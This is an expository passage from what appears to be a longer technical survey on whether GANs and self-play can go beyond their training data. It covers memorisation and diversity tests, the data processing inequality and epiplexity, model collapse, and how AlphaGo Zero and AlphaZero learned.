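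On CIFAR-10, Bai and colleagues found copying by BigGAN, but Webster and colleagues found a gap of only 0.4 per cent for DCGAN. Dataset size doesn't explain this difference, but the choice of model might, since BigGAN is more powerful and Bai and colleagues found that copying increased with a GAN's complexity. The tests also differed, because Bai and colleagues looked at the images a generator usually produces, while Webster and colleagues looked for the closest image it could produce to a given photograph. A generator might be able to reproduce seen and unseen photographs equally well, yet produce images close to the seen ones more often.

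A median can also hide a few copies. Van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, argue that a model can memorise some images while generalising well elsewhere, and that checking a few outputs can easily miss this. They tested variational autoencoders, which learn without a discriminator, by measuring how much more probable an image became when the training set included it. Some images gained far more than others, and this could happen early in training, so memorisation doesn't require excessive training. The test doesn't apply directly to standard GANs, which don't provide such probabilities. But Webster and colleagues saw something similar when a GAN trained on photographs of towers produced recognisable images of the Eiffel Tower.

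A GAN trained on a small dataset doesn't always copy it. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) describes GANs trained on points from three clusters in a space of 1,024 dimensions. With fewer training points, the generated points were further from the training set. A GAN with little data may therefore learn neither the examples nor the pattern behind them.

These tests suggest that GANs trained on tens of thousands of images mostly produce new ones, though some may be too close to the originals to count as new. The GANs therefore go beyond their training data in the mildest sense, by producing new samples of the same kind.

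### Diversity

A generator that never copies its training images could still produce the same few images repeatedly. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, tested for this with the birthday paradox. In a group of only 23 people, two probably share a birthday, because the group contains 253 pairs and any of them might match.

Suppose that a generator can produce N images, all equally probable. A batch of s images contains about s²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/N, so

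probability of at least one duplicate ≈ 1 − e^(−s²/(2N))

If half of all batches of s images contain a duplicate, N, the number of distinct images the generator can produce, is about 0.72 × s². Arora and Zhang round this to s². An image generator almost never produces exactly the same pixels twice, so they looked for near-duplicates. A program picked the 20 most similar pairs in each batch, and people judged whether any pair showed essentially the same image.

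Arora and Zhang trained several GANs on CelebA, which has roughly 200,000 photographs of faces. Batches of about 400 faces from DCGAN contained a duplicate at least half the time, so Arora and Zhang estimated that it could produce at most about 400², or 160,000, different faces, which is fewer than the number of training photographs. For ALI, a variant that also trains a network to turn images back into latent vectors, batches had to be about 1,000 faces to contain duplicates as often. That gives an estimate of about a million different faces, five times the size of the training set.

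| Generator | Training images | Estimated number of different images |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 200,000 faces | 160,000 |
| ALI | 200,000 faces | 1,000,000 |
| Stacked GAN, cars only | 5,000 cars | 2,500 |
| Stacked GAN, aeroplanes only | 5,000 aeroplanes | 250,000 |

The last two rows come from a GAN that Arora and Zhang tested separately on each class of image in CIFAR-10. Duplicates usually appeared in batches of 50 car images, but for aeroplanes the batches had to contain about 500 images.

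*High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) describes a face GAN trained on only 20,000 images. The same kind of test, with a face-recognition network used to identify matching faces, gave an estimate of about 60,000 different faces in the GAN's output.

These numbers are rough because the formula assumes every image is equally likely. Arora and Zhang give the example of a generator that produces one image 10 per cent of the time and otherwise picks from a vast range. A batch of 20 would contain that image at least twice about 61 per cent of the time, which would wrongly suggest that the generator can produce only about 400 images. Something similar happened with a GAN trained on bedroom images, where 43 of 900 images shared the same noise pattern. The test is therefore better at showing that a generator repeats itself than at counting the images it can produce.

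The duplicates didn't closely resemble any training image, so the GANs were repeating new images rather than memorized ones. Arora and colleagues' theory had allowed for such repetition, because a discriminator of limited size may fail to detect that a generator's output lacks variety. To test the connection, Arora and Zhang trained DCGANs with eight sizes of discriminator. Diversity grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off. They call this a crude first test, and it changed only the width of one design, but it supports the idea that what the discriminator can detect limits what the generator learns.

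ALI produced more distinct faces than its dataset contained, but probably far fewer than exist in the population the photographs came from. So these GANs produce more than copies of their training examples, but they don't come close to covering the training distribution.

### Novelty

*Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models* also describes tests of whether GANs produce things that never occur in their data. In one experiment, every training image contained six coloured dots, but the trained GAN produced images with four to nine. In another, each training image showed a circle that was either 30 or 40 per cent red, and the most common output was about 35 per cent red. When the two values were further apart, at 30 and 90 per cent, the outputs stayed near one or the other.

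The datasets contained between 100,000 and a million images, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the extra dots. An image with seven dots is outside the support of the training distribution, which makes it "beyond the data" in the third sense. But it is a mistake in the adversarial game, because a discriminator that could count dots would easily identify the image as generated. Variational autoencoders behaved similarly, so this novelty doesn't depend on adversarial training.

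Better feedback from the discriminator can make a generator's output less novel, as the theory predicts when the goal is to match the data. *Negative Data Augmentation* (2021) repeated the dots experiment but also showed the discriminator images with four, five and seven dots as examples of fakes. The generator then produced only images with six dots.

When the training set contained about 80 combinations of features, the models produced new combinations. These are more useful, and they meet the second sense of "beyond". The training objective doesn't specifically reward new combinations, but they arise because networks learn features that they can recombine.

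People can also push a trained generator towards unusual images. Jahanian, Chai and Isola, in *On the "Steerability" of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), found directions in the space of latent vectors that zoomed in on an object, moved it or changed its colour. Small moves in these directions gave realistic images that were less typical of the dataset, but large ones ruined the images. The range of possible changes was related to how much the training images varied. Steering therefore most clearly goes beyond the training data in the mildest sense, by making rare kinds of image easier to obtain. A person also has to choose the direction, so the result doesn't show that further adversarial training would lead the generator to produce such images.

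*Creative Adversarial Networks* (2017), by Elgammal and colleagues, changed the GAN training objective. Its discriminator learned both to recognise paintings and to classify them by style, such as Baroque or Cubism. The generator got one reward for images that the discriminator classified as art, and a second that was highest when the discriminator judged every known style equally likely. In the paper's tests, people could not distinguish the generated images from works shown at contemporary art fairs, and they rated the generated images higher on several scales.

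This is the clearest attempt to make a GAN depart from its data, since matching the data is no longer the best strategy under the new reward. The images may be outside the support of the training distribution, or they may only mix familiar features in a new way. The ratings are some evidence for the fourth sense, performing better than whoever produced the data, but only if viewers' preferences are accepted as the measure of performance. The new reward also doesn't provide new goals indefinitely, because once the generator can reliably produce art of no recognisable style, it gets no further reward from the classifier for inventing another style.

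### What more training does

On a small dataset, training may break down before the generator learns much. Karras, Aila and colleagues (2020) found in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* that the discriminator typically overfits, which eventually makes training diverge. A discriminator that recognises the particular training images can reject any other image, however realistic, so its scores give the generator little useful guidance.

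One remedy for overfitting is to vary the images the discriminator sees and adjust the amount of variation during training. With only a few thousand images, this method often matched the results of StyleGAN2 trained on ten times as many. On CIFAR-10, it improved the best FID from 5.59 to 2.42. So overfitting had stopped earlier GANs from learning all they could from their data.

Stabilising the discriminator doesn't necessarily stop the generator from copying. Bai and colleagues tested BigGAN with a related method that also alters the images shown to the discriminator. The method improved image quality, but BigGAN trained this way copied more than either of the two simpler GANs in the comparison. They also found that BigGAN's images moved closer to the training images as training went on, which agrees with Yang and E's account of memorisation.

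A new opponent can give the generator more to learn, as a bigger dataset can. A separate classifier can often recognise a GAN's images even after the GAN's own discriminator has finished training. In *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated “knowledge gaps”*, Pathak and Dufour (2023) asked what happens if new GANs have to fool that classifier too.

Their main experiment used StyleGAN2 and a collection of 70,000 photographs of faces called FFHQ, and had five rounds:

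1. In the first round, they trained a group of ordinary GANs and then trained classifiers to tell the GANs' images from real photographs.
2. In each later round, they trained new GANs from random weights. Each had its own discriminator and also had to fool one classifier from every earlier round.
3. They then trained new classifiers on those GANs' images.

If D is the GAN's own discriminator and C_j is the classifier from round j, the generator in round i learns by reducing

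L = −E[log D(G(z)) + φ × (log C_1(G(z)) + … + log C_(i−1)(G(z)))]

D and C_j give the probability that an image is real, and φ controls how much weight the classifiers have. Setting φ to 0.001 was enough for the GANs to learn to fool the earlier classifiers. The table shows how often classifiers recognised images from GANs they had not been trained on.

| Round | Recognised by first-round classifiers | Recognised by classifiers from the same round | FID |
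|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 36.98 |
| 2 | 2.8% | 99.6% | 36.62 |
| 3 | 3.7% | 95.7% | 36.67 |
| 4 | 4.7% | 93.1% | 36.39 |
| 5 | 5.3% | 85.8% | 36.83 |

The new GANs avoided the faults that earlier classifiers had learned to recognise, but developed new ones. These were similar enough across separately trained GANs that a new classifier could find them. Over five rounds of this competition, the GANs kept changing, but image quality stayed about the same.

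The decline from 99.6 to 85.8 per cent might mean that the faults were becoming fewer, or just that they were becoming less alike, since the classifiers were trained on one group of GANs and tested on another. Pathak and Dufour favour the second explanation.

When the GANs had to fool only the classifier from the previous round, they appeared to alternate between two sets of faults, and a classifier from two rounds earlier could easily recognise their images. Similar cycling occurs in simple mathematical games. Here, a memory of past opponents prevented it, much as POET's archive of walkers guards against losing old skills.

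GANs that learned to fool one kind of classifier didn't always fool another. Those trained to fool ResNet-50 could fool other copies of it, but a different network, Inception-v3, still recognised about half of their images. A small DCGAN trained on handwritten digits did worse. It failed to fool classifiers that weren't used in its training, and giving the training classifier more weight eventually ruined the digits.

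These results are evidence that a new opponent isn't enough to repair a generator's remaining faults. The GANs seem to have had room to improve, because others have reported an FID below 4 for StyleGAN2 on the same faces at the same resolution. But every round started from random weights, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if one generator kept learning from a long series of opponents.

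### Better GANs with the same target

Later work shows that GANs themselves could still improve a good deal. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2024), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, introduced R3GAN, which combines a more stable form of training with a more modern network design. Its discriminator gives each image a score and learns by comparing a real image x with a generated one. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the following quantity and the generator to lower it:

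V = E[log σ(D(x) − D(G(z)))], where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

In the original game, a generator may be able to move all its images just past a single boundary between "generated" and "real" without covering the variety in the data. Comparing images in pairs puts a boundary near each real image, which makes it harder for the generator to leave out part of the data. But this alone doesn't guarantee that training converges, so R3GAN also uses zero-centred gradient penalties on both real and generated images. Huang and colleagues prove that with these penalties, training converges if it starts close enough to the equilibrium.

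"The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline" compares R3GAN with earlier GANs and with diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator that usually works by removing noise in many steps. The comparison uses FID, which measures how far the distribution of generated images is from that of real images, so lower is better.

| Dataset | R3GAN | Earlier GAN | Best diffusion model in the comparison |
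|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ faces | 2.77 | 3.78 (StyleGAN2) | 4.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.97 | 2.42 (StyleGAN2 with varied images) | 2.48 |

The new training method seems to account for only part of the gain. On the faces, it lowered the FID of a stripped-down StyleGAN2 from 12.46 to 11.65. Most of the remaining improvement came after Huang and colleagues changed the network design and tuned and lengthened the training.

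Some GANs in the comparison scored even better, with FIDs as low as 1.36 on the faces. Huang and colleagues list these separately because they use features learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network that calculates FID also learned from ImageNet, so these GANs may score better partly because they use similar features, as well as because they produce better images.

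None of these scores shows that a GAN has gone beyond its training distribution. R3GAN is still trained to match its data. FID measures how close generated images are to real ones, so a generator whose faces were systematically better than the photographs by some human standard could get a worse score. FID also doesn't penalise copying. Webster and colleagues found that it did not detect clear memorisation by GLO, and van den Burg and Williams note that a model that memorised its whole training set would score almost perfectly.

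## Whether training can create information that the data lack

A GAN learns about the world only from its training images. A basic theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, implies that nothing a computer derives from those images can carry more information about the world than the images do. The theorem covers any training method, so self-play and synthetic data seem unable to add such information either.

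### The data processing inequality

Let W be an unknown fact about the world, X the training data, M the model that learns from them, and Y the samples that the model generates. They form a chain:

W → X → M → Y

Each item depends on the earlier ones only through the item just before it. The model, for example, has no contact with the world except through the data. The mutual information I(W; X) is the average number of bits by which X reduces an ideal observer's uncertainty about W. The inequality says that this number can't rise along the chain:

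I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; M) ≤ I(W; X)

The proof is short. The information that X and Y jointly carry about W can be split in two ways:

I(W; X, Y) = I(W; X) + I(W; Y | X) = I(W; Y) + I(W; X | Y)

An observer who already has X learns nothing more about W from Y, so I(W; Y | X) = 0. The term I(W; X | Y) can't be negative, so I(W; Y) can't exceed I(W; X). The same argument works for M.

Suppose W is the result of a fair coin toss, and X is a report of it that is right 90 per cent of the time. The report carries 0.53 bits about the toss. If a model repeats the report correctly 90 per cent of the time, each sample carries 0.32 bits about the toss. With a million samples, you could be almost certain what the report said, but the samples couldn't carry more than 0.53 bits about the toss.

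Adding an opponent doesn't raise this limit. In a GAN, the discriminator gets its information about the world from the same images, and the generator's random inputs are independent of W. The limit rises, to I(W; X, V), only if training also uses another source V that depends on W, such as a robot arm's attempts to lift an object.

Two related results concern systems that start from rules alone. A deterministic program f can't increase Shannon entropy, which measures the average uncertainty in a random quantity, so H(f(X)) ≤ H(X). Nor can it add much to Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length of the shortest program that prints x:

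K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, and the training method is also a short program. Even its random choices can come from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic program that expands a short random seed into a long string that looks random. The trained network therefore contains almost no information, whether measured by Shannon entropy or Kolmogorov complexity.

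### The reply from limited computation

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this conclusion reveals a gap in the measures. Shannon's and Kolmogorov's measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out perfect chess from the rules by examining every possible continuation, and would have no use for AlphaZero's network. Real observers have limited computing power, so the network is far more useful to them than the rules.

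The network's tens of millions of parameters are weak evidence by themselves that it has gained information from training, because an untrained network has just as many. A better measure has to separate what a network has learned from its size.

Their measure starts from a code with two parts. To send somebody a dataset X, one can first send a program P that predicts such data, and then send whatever the predictions leave open. If the program has to run within a time limit T, the best choice is

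P\* = the P that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and P(X) is the probability it gives to the data. The two parts define two quantities:

- Epiplexity, S_T(X) = |P\*|, is the structure that the observer has to learn.
- Time-bounded entropy, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P\*(X)], is what still looks random.

A million coin tosses have a time-bounded entropy of about a million bits but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every sequence the same probability. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. Photographs and English text have some of both.

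Computation can increase the information in data for an observer with limited computing time. For example, a good pseudorandom generator might turn a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The Shannon entropy remains 256 bits, but to an observer who can't recover the seed, the output looks like nearly a million bits of randomness. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this, on the standard but unproven assumption that secure generators exist. The result helps a learner very little, though, because the output contains almost no structure to learn.

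Their theorem about structure is much weaker. Under a similar assumption, they prove that the epiplexity of some distributions grows at least in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the data, and they call this a very modest amount. The claim that computation can create a lot of structure therefore depends mainly on their experiments.

### Estimating epiplexity from a loss curve

Nobody can search through every possible program, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks instead. Storing all of a network's weights would overstate what it had learned. Their simpler estimate uses the record of its training:

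|P| ≈ Σ (log₂ 1/P_i(Z_i) − log₂ 1/P_M(Z_i))

Z_i is the i-th training example, P_i is the model just before it trains on that example, and P_M is the final model. The sum is the area between the loss curve and the final loss.

Suppose a model trains on four blocks of 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) each. Its average loss is 5 bits per token on the first block, then 3, 2.2 and 2, and its final loss is 2. The estimate adds up the loss above that final level, which gives 3,000 + 1,000 + 200 + 0, or 4,200 bits. With pure noise the loss never falls, so the estimate is zero. With a trivial pattern the loss falls almost at once, so the estimate is small. The estimate is large only when the loss falls by a lot over many tokens.

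A more rigorous method trains a student network on samples from a teacher network and adds up how far their predictions differ at each step. It typically takes two to ten times as long as the simpler method. The simpler method's estimate is usually several times larger, but the two methods rank datasets similarly. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither method provides a low-compute signal that training could directly optimise, so a self-play system can't easily use epiplexity as a reward.

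### Structure from simple rules

Conway's Game of Life shows how simple rules can produce something worth learning. Each cell in a grid is either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. These rules are enough to simulate any starting pattern.

Simulation takes time, however, and an observer with little time can do better by learning about the objects that appear. One of them, the glider, is a group of five live cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. Someone who knows this can predict where an undisturbed glider will be after 400 steps without simulating any of them. To predict a whole board, the observer must also know about other objects and what happens when they collide. All of this knowledge follows from the rules, but it takes much longer to write down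 than they do.

Finzi and colleagues haven't proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of this effect. They measured epiplexity on simpler systems made of a single row of cells. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours, so a table of eight entries defines the rule. The researchers trained language models to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps.

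| Rule | What a cell does at each step | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Takes the opposite state to its left neighbour | Low | Low |
| 30 | Turns on if its left neighbour is on, or if it or its right neighbour is on, but not both | High | Low |
| 54 | Switches state if at least one neighbour is on | Medium | High |

Under rule 15, the row after 48 steps is the original row moved 48 places to the right, and the models learned this quickly. They made no progress under rule 30, while their predictions under rule 54 kept improving with more training. All three programs are about equally short and use the same amount of computation, so neither length nor running time determines how much a learner can learn from a program's output.

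Another experiment with rule 54 shows how much epiplexity depends on the observer. One kind of model predicted the row after 64 steps directly, while another wrote out every fourth state along the way. With little computing power, direct prediction worked better, and its epiplexity rose as computing power increased. Above a certain level, the step-by-step model suddenly did better and epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think that this model had probably learned the simple rule itself, and that the extra structure had been useful only as a shortcut for models without enough computing power for the full calculation. They expect such drops to be rare with natural data.

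A model may also have to learn skills that nobody used to produce its data. A mystery writer can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the murderer's name has to reason from the clues. In a test of this idea, a program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities. The models saw only part of the table, so they had to estimate the rest from the earlier symbols in each sequence. They learned to do this, although the program never estimated anything.

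This qualifies the view that a model trained to match a distribution learns only what went into making the data. But the argument is about models that calculate how probable the data are. A GAN's generator only has to produce samples, which can be much easier. Its discriminator may need to calculate probabilities, since the ideal score for an image depends on how probable that image is under the training distribution.

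### What each side establishes

The number 8,051 is the product of 83 and 97. In Shannon's sense, finding these factors adds no information, because the product already determines them. Finding them still takes computation, and for a product of several hundred digits it may be infeasible. The data processing inequality and the reply to it are both correct, because the inequality limits what an ideal observer could conclude, while epiplexity measures what an observer with limited computing power has to learn.

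Training can derive consequences of information a system already has. The best move in a chess position follows from the rules, and a theorem follows from its axioms. In Abreu and colleagues' test, the birthplace of a person's mother followed from facts that two experts had supplied. Self-play might find any of these consequences.

Adversarial training can't reveal a person's birthplace if no document records it and nothing else in the data depends on it. A model could still give a plausible answer, and a second model could learn to accept it, but neither would have any information about the true birthplace. Nor can training reveal an untested drug's side effects, unless they follow from facts and laws that the system already has.

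Finzi and colleagues suggest that synthetic data could in principle replace all natural data if a large enough computer could simulate the processes that create it. But the simulation would still need to start from the right conditions, because facts such as who was born where can't be derived from the laws of physics alone.

Training may fail to find an answer even when the answer follows from the rules. Rules 30 and 54 both determine a row's future, yet the models learned nothing useful about that future under rule 30.

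A fixed dataset also limits how much a learner can get from it. Finzi and colleagues combined their estimate with published formulas for how loss falls as models and datasets grow, and found that epiplexity levels off as computing power increases if the dataset stays the same. For text, doubling the dataset raises that limit by about 64 per cent. Self-play keeps producing new data, so this limit doesn't apply to it, but the new data still have to contain structure that the model hasn't learned.

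### Structure that may not transfer

A dataset can have high epiplexity and still teach a model nothing useful for a particular task. Finzi and colleagues stress that the measure doesn't depend on what the structure in the data is about and doesn't guarantee that a model will do well on unfamiliar tasks.

Their evidence that it sometimes helps includes an experiment with chess games from Lichess. Some models saw the moves of each game followed by the final position, and others saw the final position first. Working out the moves from the position is harder, and the position-first order had both higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples of each new task, the two kinds of model solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the position-first models were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

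The games were the same in both cases, so the order alone changed how much the models learned. But the improvement appeared on only one of the two tasks.

### Learnable information in self-play on code

In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues use epiplexity to examine why loops between language models stall. They argue that a loop keeps improving only if each round's data contain more learnable information than the previous round's, and they propose three conditions for this.

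Proposing a problem or verifying an answer often takes less skill than solving the problem, so a model can set itself tasks that stretch its abilities. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard. As the solver improves, the proposer and verifier must improve too, or the tasks become too easy. If the tasks are too far beyond the solver's ability, it learns little from them.

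The solver's capacity also has to grow, through either more parameters or more computation per answer. Otherwise it may be unable to learn the more complex structure in later tasks.

Finally, the system has to look for information outside itself, for example by retrieving documents related to its recent mistakes. This condition reflects the main point of the data processing inequality, which is that a closed loop has only the information it started with. Liu and colleagues add that a fixed collection of documents isn't enough, because the loop will eventually return to the same material.

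They tested parts of this account on three kinds of programming task from *Absolute Zero*, the system in which Python checks the answers:

- Deduction: predict a program's output from its input.
- Abduction: find an input that produces a given output.
- Induction: write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs.

Three proposer models wrote the tasks, and solver models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters learned from them. Stronger proposers produced data with higher epiplexity, and induction tasks had much higher epiplexity than the other two kinds. Epiplexity rose and then fell as solver size increased.

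Liu and colleagues suggest that the largest solvers memorised the data and stopped learning its structure. They compare this to the drop under rule 54, but there the models seem to have learned a simpler rule, which is different from memorising. Alternatively, the larger solvers may already have learned more about code. Their loss would then start lower and fall less, which would make the estimate smaller.

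They also ran nine rounds of self-play with Qwen2.5 3B, a model with three billion parameters. The table gives the estimated epiplexity of each round's data in thousands of bits.

| Round | Induction | Abduction | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7 | 48.8 | 146.2 |
| 2 | 76.7 | 49.4 | 156.3 |
| 3 | 458.9 | 49.2 | 148.9 |
| 4 | 459.6 | 162.5 | 157.4 |
| 5 | 76.5 | 50.2 | 45.4 |
| 6 | 76.7 | 177.6 | 45.2 |
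| 7 | 462.1 | 181.3 | 151.7 |
| 8 | 77.2 | 183.3 | 151.8 |
| 9 | 474.3 | 49.2 | 160.0 |

Epiplexity fluctuated without rising steadily. The solver's average reward ended higher than it started on all three kinds of task, going from 0.147 to 0.941 on abduction. The proposer's reward on abduction fell from −0.152 to −0.458 over the same period, as one would expect if its tasks were becoming too easy. A rising solver reward can therefore be a poor sign of whether the solver can still learn from the loop.

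The fluctuations may be partly an artefact. In each column, the values jump between two levels and mostly change little within each. The researchers trained a model on each dataset several times and took the estimate from the pass with the shortest total code. If two passes were nearly tied, a slight change in the data could switch the choice between them and make the estimate jump. But even if the jumps aren't real, the numbers don't show the steady growth the theory requires.

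This is one run of one small model, and Liu and colleagues call their experiments diagnostic. They acknowledge that epiplexity isn't yet widely validated and that more learnable information doesn't necessarily mean better answers. The experiments also don't include a loop that meets all three conditions, so they don't show that meeting them would sustain improvement.

### Retraining on unfiltered samples

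A training loop with no judge can lose information it started with. Researchers call this model collapse. The first model learns from real data, each later model learns from the previous model's samples, and each is worse than the last.

Rare examples are especially easy to lose. Suppose that one photograph in 100 shows a person with an unusual hat, and that each model reproduces the proportions in its training set exactly. A batch of 100 samples has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such hat. A model trained on that batch never learns about the hat, and no later model can recover it. Because each model learns from the previous model's samples, information about the world can only stay the same or shrink with each generation.

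In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) point out that earlier studies of collapse, including work by Shumailov and colleagues, largely assumed that each round's samples replaced the previous data. They compared replacement with keeping the original data and adding each new batch to it. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

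When new samples replaced the old data, the models' loss on unseen stories rose from round to round. When the data accumulated, the loss stayed level or fell. The larger amount of data explained only part of this difference, because models trained on equally large datasets of only new samples still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories in this experiment, so keeping the original data helped even though they weren't written by humans.

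A simple mathematical model gives the same ranking. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider a series of linear models, each fitted to noisy outputs of earlier ones:

| Data in each round | How the error builds up | Error after 100 rounds, if the first round's is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| New samples replace the old data | 1 + 1 + 1 + … | 100 |
| New samples only, in ever larger batches | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … | about 5.2 |
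| Original data kept, new samples added | At most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … | less than 1.65 |

Keeping the data didn't work perfectly in every experiment. With variational autoencoders trained on photographs of faces, error still rose slowly, and later models stopped producing details such as glasses.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024), however, finds that mixing real and synthetic data generally does not prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *Position* (2025) replies that error stays bounded when data accumulate, even though the real share shrinks towards zero. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* compares the mixture with the same amount of purely real data, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether error grows without limit. Keeping the original data could prevent unlimited growth in error and still leave a model worse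 than one trained only on real data.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. That can't apply to every kind of self-play, because AlphaZero trained only on games it generated and became stronger. The rules of chess determined the result of each game, while nothing in the collapse experiments separated good samples from bad ones.

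## What self-play in games with fixed rules has achieved

Adversarial training has had its clearest successes in board games. Programs that began with random moves and played only against themselves became stronger than any human at Go. Researchers took longer to notice that a program trained this way can beat its earlier versions and every human professional, yet still lose to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

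### How AlphaGo Zero learned

The original AlphaGo was first trained on games by human experts and then improved through self-play, and a later version beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It combines a neural network with a look-ahead search. Given a board position, the network outputs a probability p for each move and a number v between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win.

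Training repeats four steps:

1. The search improves on the network's first choice of move. It explores 1,600 continuations, using p to decide which moves to try and v to evaluate the positions they lead to.
2. The program plays a move, favouring those that the search explored most. It does this for both sides until the game ends.
3. The rules determine the winner. Each position in the game gets a label z, which is +1 if the player whose turn it was went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
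4. The network trains to bring v closer to z, and p closer to π, the proportions in which the search explored the moves.

At each point in a continuation, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N_total / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average evaluation of the positions reached through a move, P is the probability the network gives that move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, N_total is the number of tries for all moves from that position, and c controls how much the search explores.

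Suppose c is 1 and the network gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B a probability of 0.3. After 100 tries, A has had 80 and averages 0.1, while B has had 20 and averages 0.2. A scores 0.1 + 0.7 × 10/81 = 0.19 and B scores 0.2 + 0.3 × 10/21 = 0.34, so the search tries B next. If B keeps doing well, it ends up with more tries than A, and the network learns to give it a higher probability than A.

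The quantity that training reduces combines both lessons:

L = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

The full version adds a small penalty on large weights.

The network learns by imitating the search, which plays better than the network alone. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games, the fully trained network was rated 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching, and 5,185 with the search. As the network improves, the search built on it improves too, so the network still has a stronger player to imitate. The chess networks trained on Lichess games had no target that improved with them, because they learned only to predict what people had played.

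Most evaluations in the search come from the network, so its mistakes could in principle reinforce themselves, as they can when a language model votes on its own answers. The results of finished games counteract this. If the network overrates some kind of position, players will keep losing from it, and training will lower the estimate. But this correction applies only to the kinds of position that occur in the program's own games.

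To keep those games varied, Silver and colleagues also added random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, so that unlikely moves got a chance. They let a new version take over generating training games only if it won more than 55 per cent of 400 games against the best version so far, to keep the players strong.

### Match results and ratings

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) introduced AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero always generated games with its latest network, without first testing it against the best earlier version.

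| Program and game | Training time | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 3 days | AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | Won 100 of 100 |
| Larger AlphaGo Zero, Go | 40 days | AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 | Won 89 of 100 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | Elmo, a champion program | Won 91.2% |
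| AlphaZero, Go | 13 days | The 3-day AlphaGo Zero | Won 61% |

The two AlphaGo Zero runs produced 4.9 million and 29 million games. In the 2017 preprint on AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues report 44 million games of chess and 24 million of shogi, from runs of the same length as those in the table. Training was short but used a huge amount of computing, with 5,000 specialised processors generating AlphaZero's games. The results seem robust. Independent training runs reached similar strength, and DeepMind (2018), the company behind these programs, reports that AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong library of opening moves.

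AlphaGo Zero's rating rose smoothly during training, without the oscillations or sudden forgetting that people expected from earlier research. After 3 hours, its play focused on capturing stones, like a human beginner's. By 19 hours, its play reflected the basics of territory and of which groups of stones can survive. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours.

In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after 4 of its 9 hours of training. It scored 57 per cent in their final match, counting a draw as half a win, which corresponds to a lead of about 50 Elo points. The last 5 hours may therefore have added relatively little, although the comparison is rough because the training ratings came from much faster games. Frequent draws also keep rating gaps small. Chess is probably a draw when neither side makes a mistake, so even a perfect player could not beat a very strong one by much. In a game with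 fixed rules, the limit on improvement is perfect play rather than the level of any human.

### Why this counts as going beyond human data

To compare self-play with imitation, Silver and colleagues trained a second network, with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict the moves of strong human players. It predicted about 60 per cent of them correctly, more than AlphaGo Zero did. But within its first 24 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was beating the player trained on human games.

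AlphaGo Zero also found strategies that human players did not know. It rediscovered several standard corner sequences, used some of them for a while, and later favored new variations. It learned about "ladders", zigzag chases that can run across the whole board, only late in training, although human beginners learn them early.

AlphaGo Zero's victory over AlphaGo Master suggests that human games weren't a useful starting point in the long run. Master used the same learning method and network design but started from human data. The match doesn't isolate the effect of those data, though, because Master also used hand-designed board features.

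The rules, which supplied the external signal, gave AlphaGo Zero the winner of each game, the legal moves, and the position each move led to. Its designers also supplied the grid shape of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position produces an equivalent one. AlphaZero did not use these symmetries. The rules therefore already implied everything either program discovered, in the sense of information theory, but no human had worked it out.

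Few other problems provide as good a training signal as games with fixed rules. A program that knows the rules can simulate any move perfectly before playing it, and can score millions of finished games without error and with little computation.

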